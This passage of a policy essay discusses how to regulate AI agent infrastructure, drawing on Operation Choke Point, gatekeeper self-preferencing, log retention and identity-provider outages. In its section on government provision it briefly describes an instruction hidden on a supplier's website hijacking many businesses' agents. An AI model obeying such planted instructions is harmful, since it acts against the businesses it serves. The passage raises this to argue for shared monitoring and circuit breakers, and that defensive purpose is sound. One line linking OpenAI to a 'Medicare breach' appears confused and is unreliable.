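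But the Justice Department's subpoenas came with a list of "high-risk" businesses from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures and supervises banks. The list included payday lenders, pawn shops and sellers of firearms and ammunition, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Operation Choke Point terminated* (2017). Most of these businesses were legal, but a bank that earned $5,000 a year from a pawn shop had little reason to spend $50,000 answering questions about it. If the bank closed the account, the pawn shop had no official order to appeal.

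Payday lenders sued in 2014, and in July 2017 a federal court let their due process claims go ahead, according to National Law Review's *FDIC Settles Operation Choke Point Lawsuit* (2019). The next month the Justice Department ended Operation Choke Point and called it a "misguided initiative", as Charity & Security Network reports. In the 2019 settlement, the FDIC acknowledged that "certain employees acted in a manner inconsistent with FDIC policies" (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC settles Operation Choke Point lawsuit* (2019)). The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator the lenders had also sued, denied taking part in the operation.

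A few years later, the crypto industry made a similar complaint about letters the FDIC sent banks in 2022 and 2023, asking them to pause services for crypto clients. The industry calls this Operation Choke Point 2.0. The letters became public only after a lawsuit on behalf of the crypto exchange Coinbase.

The economist James Broughel argues that the problem in both episodes was whom officials targeted, not their use of intermediaries. Officials went after legal businesses they disliked, and used bank supervision because no statute would have let them act directly. He considers it legitimate to reach wrongdoers through firms they depend on, provided the rule targets "conduct no one defends" and the government applies it openly, through law. Sometimes this is the only way to reach them, as when an agent has no traceable owner.

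This is mostly right, but the standard covers fewer cases than it seems to. Nobody defends card theft, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a runtime should keep logs for 30 days or 90. Most duties in a runtime law are precautions like log retention. They have an even greater need for the openness Broughel wants, because officials can use a technical requirement as a pretext for acting against a company they dislike.

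Broughel also suggests a small fee on each transaction by an agent, collected by payment processors and sellers of computing power. Because everyone would pay the fee, officials would not decide whom to exclude. At a tenth of a cent per tool call, a task of 100 calls would cost ten cents, while an abuser making ten million calls would pay $10,000. The fee would discourage spam much better than fraud, because it would be too small to deter a swindler who expects to steal $20,000 in one transfer.

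Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that such powers spread even when a law creates them openly. His example is China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended the requirement to public generative AI services in 2023. Registration was meant to be a light requirement, but regulators began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and political content, which turned registration into licensing. Loesel was arguing for voluntary testing instead of government review of models before release, so his objection applies to duties on developers as well as on chokepoints.

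Loesel goes too far in calling political misuse of such a chokepoint inevitable. Operation Choke Point did end, though only after four years and a change of President. But in that case, as in the Chinese example, officials gained power by delaying or hinting, without issuing a decision that anyone could challenge. A statute on agents could limit this by making a registration take effect automatically if the regulator hasn't decided within, say, 30 days. It could also list the grounds for refusal and let only the legislature add to them.

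The FDIC's reforms are a useful model. Its staff must now put any recommendation to close an account in writing, a senior official must review it, and the board must be told, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDIC Settlement with Payday Lenders Drives One More Nail* (2019). A law on agents should also give the excluded company a copy of the recommendation and the right to sue the agency. The courts already offer some protection. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce insurers into dropping a client to punish its speech. However, a runtime company that lost access for other reasons could not rely on that decision.

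### When a gatekeeper favours its own agent

A gatekeeper may exclude rivals without openly refusing them. Alan Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* gives examples such as higher request limits for preferred agents and bot detection that secretly exempts some of them. Chan had not yet seen clear evidence of this, but recommends that governments watch for it.

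The obvious test is to compare how often a gatekeeper refuses requests from its own agent and from rivals' agents. Suppose a connector company refuses 20 of 1,000 requests from its own agent and 50 of 1,000 from a rival's. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. With only 100 requests from each agent, a difference between two refusals and five could easily be chance, so the test does little to protect a start-up with few users.

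Even a large difference in refusal rates can arise without discrimination. Suppose the connector refuses 1% of searches and 10% of purchases, whichever agent sends them. If nine-tenths of the in-house agent's requests are searches and the rest are purchases, the connector will refuse 1.9% of them. If the rival's requests are half searches and half purchases, it will refuse 5.5%. The inspector should therefore compare searches with searches and purchases with purchases, or rerun the rival's refused requests with only the agent's name changed. She should also measure delays, because an agent that waits ten seconds for every answer will lose customers even if the connector refuses none of its requests.

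The statute has to give companies that lose access a right to reasons and an appeal, because the US Constitution's guarantee of due process binds only governments. A runtime that blocks thousands of actions a day can't hold a hearing for each one, so a short reason and a way for the user to approve the action may be enough. When a gatekeeper suspends a whole agent or runtime, it should give full reasons, and someone outside the gatekeeper should review the decision.

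Detailed reasons for an exclusion can teach an attacker how to avoid a check. The gatekeeper could give the appeal body its full evidence but tell the excluded company only which rule it broke and what it must fix. Users should also be able to appeal. If an identity provider suspends the bakery owner's login by mistake, her agent can't pay any supplier, and she has more reason to appeal than the company that made the agent.

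### What records and shared logins can cost

Logs that help inspectors would also be useful to thieves. In 2024 intruders reportedly took about 6.5 terabytes of data from MediSecure, an Australian electronic prescription company, exposing contact and health information of about 12.9 million people. The Department of Home Affairs' *MediSecure Cyber Security Incident* records that the company entered voluntary administration, a form of insolvency, 19 days after the government learned of the breach. Fining a company in that position would achieve very little.

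A regulator doesn't need a central store of agents' tool calls, which would be an even more attractive target. Inspectors can sample the logs that runtime companies keep, and the regulator can hold only the hashes needed to check whether anyone has altered those logs.

Deleting logs quickly also protects privacy, but it can destroy evidence. OpenAI may have needed 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a rule requiring it to delete its records after 30 days could have hidden the breach permanently. One compromise is to keep the content of tool calls for 90 days and a record of only the agent, the service, the time and the decision for a year or two.

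Identity providers create a different risk because many services stop working when one provider fails. On 20 August 2026, OpenAI's status page read "all signups and logins are down", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI outage impacts logins, ChatGPT and APIs* (2026). If the law required agents to renew a credential every ten minutes and one company issued every credential, a similar outage would stop all agents within ten minutes, including those that order medicines for hospitals.

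A second provider would greatly reduce downtime if the two failed independently. A provider that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, but two independent ones would be down together for only about half a minute. But providers that rent servers from the same cloud company are not independent. A statute could also let services accept recently expired credentials for low-risk actions during an outage, while payments to new recipients would have to wait. That exception would need a short time limit, or thieves would have a reason to cause outages.

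### What governments should provide themselves

Chan thinks governments seldom need to run these services themselves, even if private gatekeepers can abuse their position or fail. Customers want tools that help users control agents, and protocols that let agents deal with websites and each other, so companies will build them, as Google and others already do.

They have less reason to protect against failures that affect everyone. In Chan's example, several businesses use the same company's agent to manage their stock, and one instruction hidden on a supplier's website could hijack all their agents. Shared monitoring could reveal the pattern, and a "circuit breaker" could briefly restrict agents in an emergency. In finance, similar measures came only after disasters. American regulators standardised circuit breakers after the 1987 stock market crash, and Congress created a council to watch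 for systemic risks after the 2008 financial crisis.

Chan thinks only one task clearly needs a government: giving agents' protocols a way to check official identity documents. For other tasks, Chan recommends monitoring first, then standards, regulation or public institutions if private services prove insecure or unfair. Governments may lack the technical skill to build such systems, and people may avoid using them for fear of surveillance.

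The case for public provision is stronger if registration is compulsory. Chan was mostly considering services that companies would offer anyway, but a law requiring every agent to carry an identifier would give the firms that issue them captive customers. A free public option would stop those firms from charging small developers too much. But it would also let the government refuse identifiers directly, with no bank in between that could object. The government could limit its role by confirming the bakery owner's identity once and letting her choose a private provider to issue and revoke her agent's tokens.
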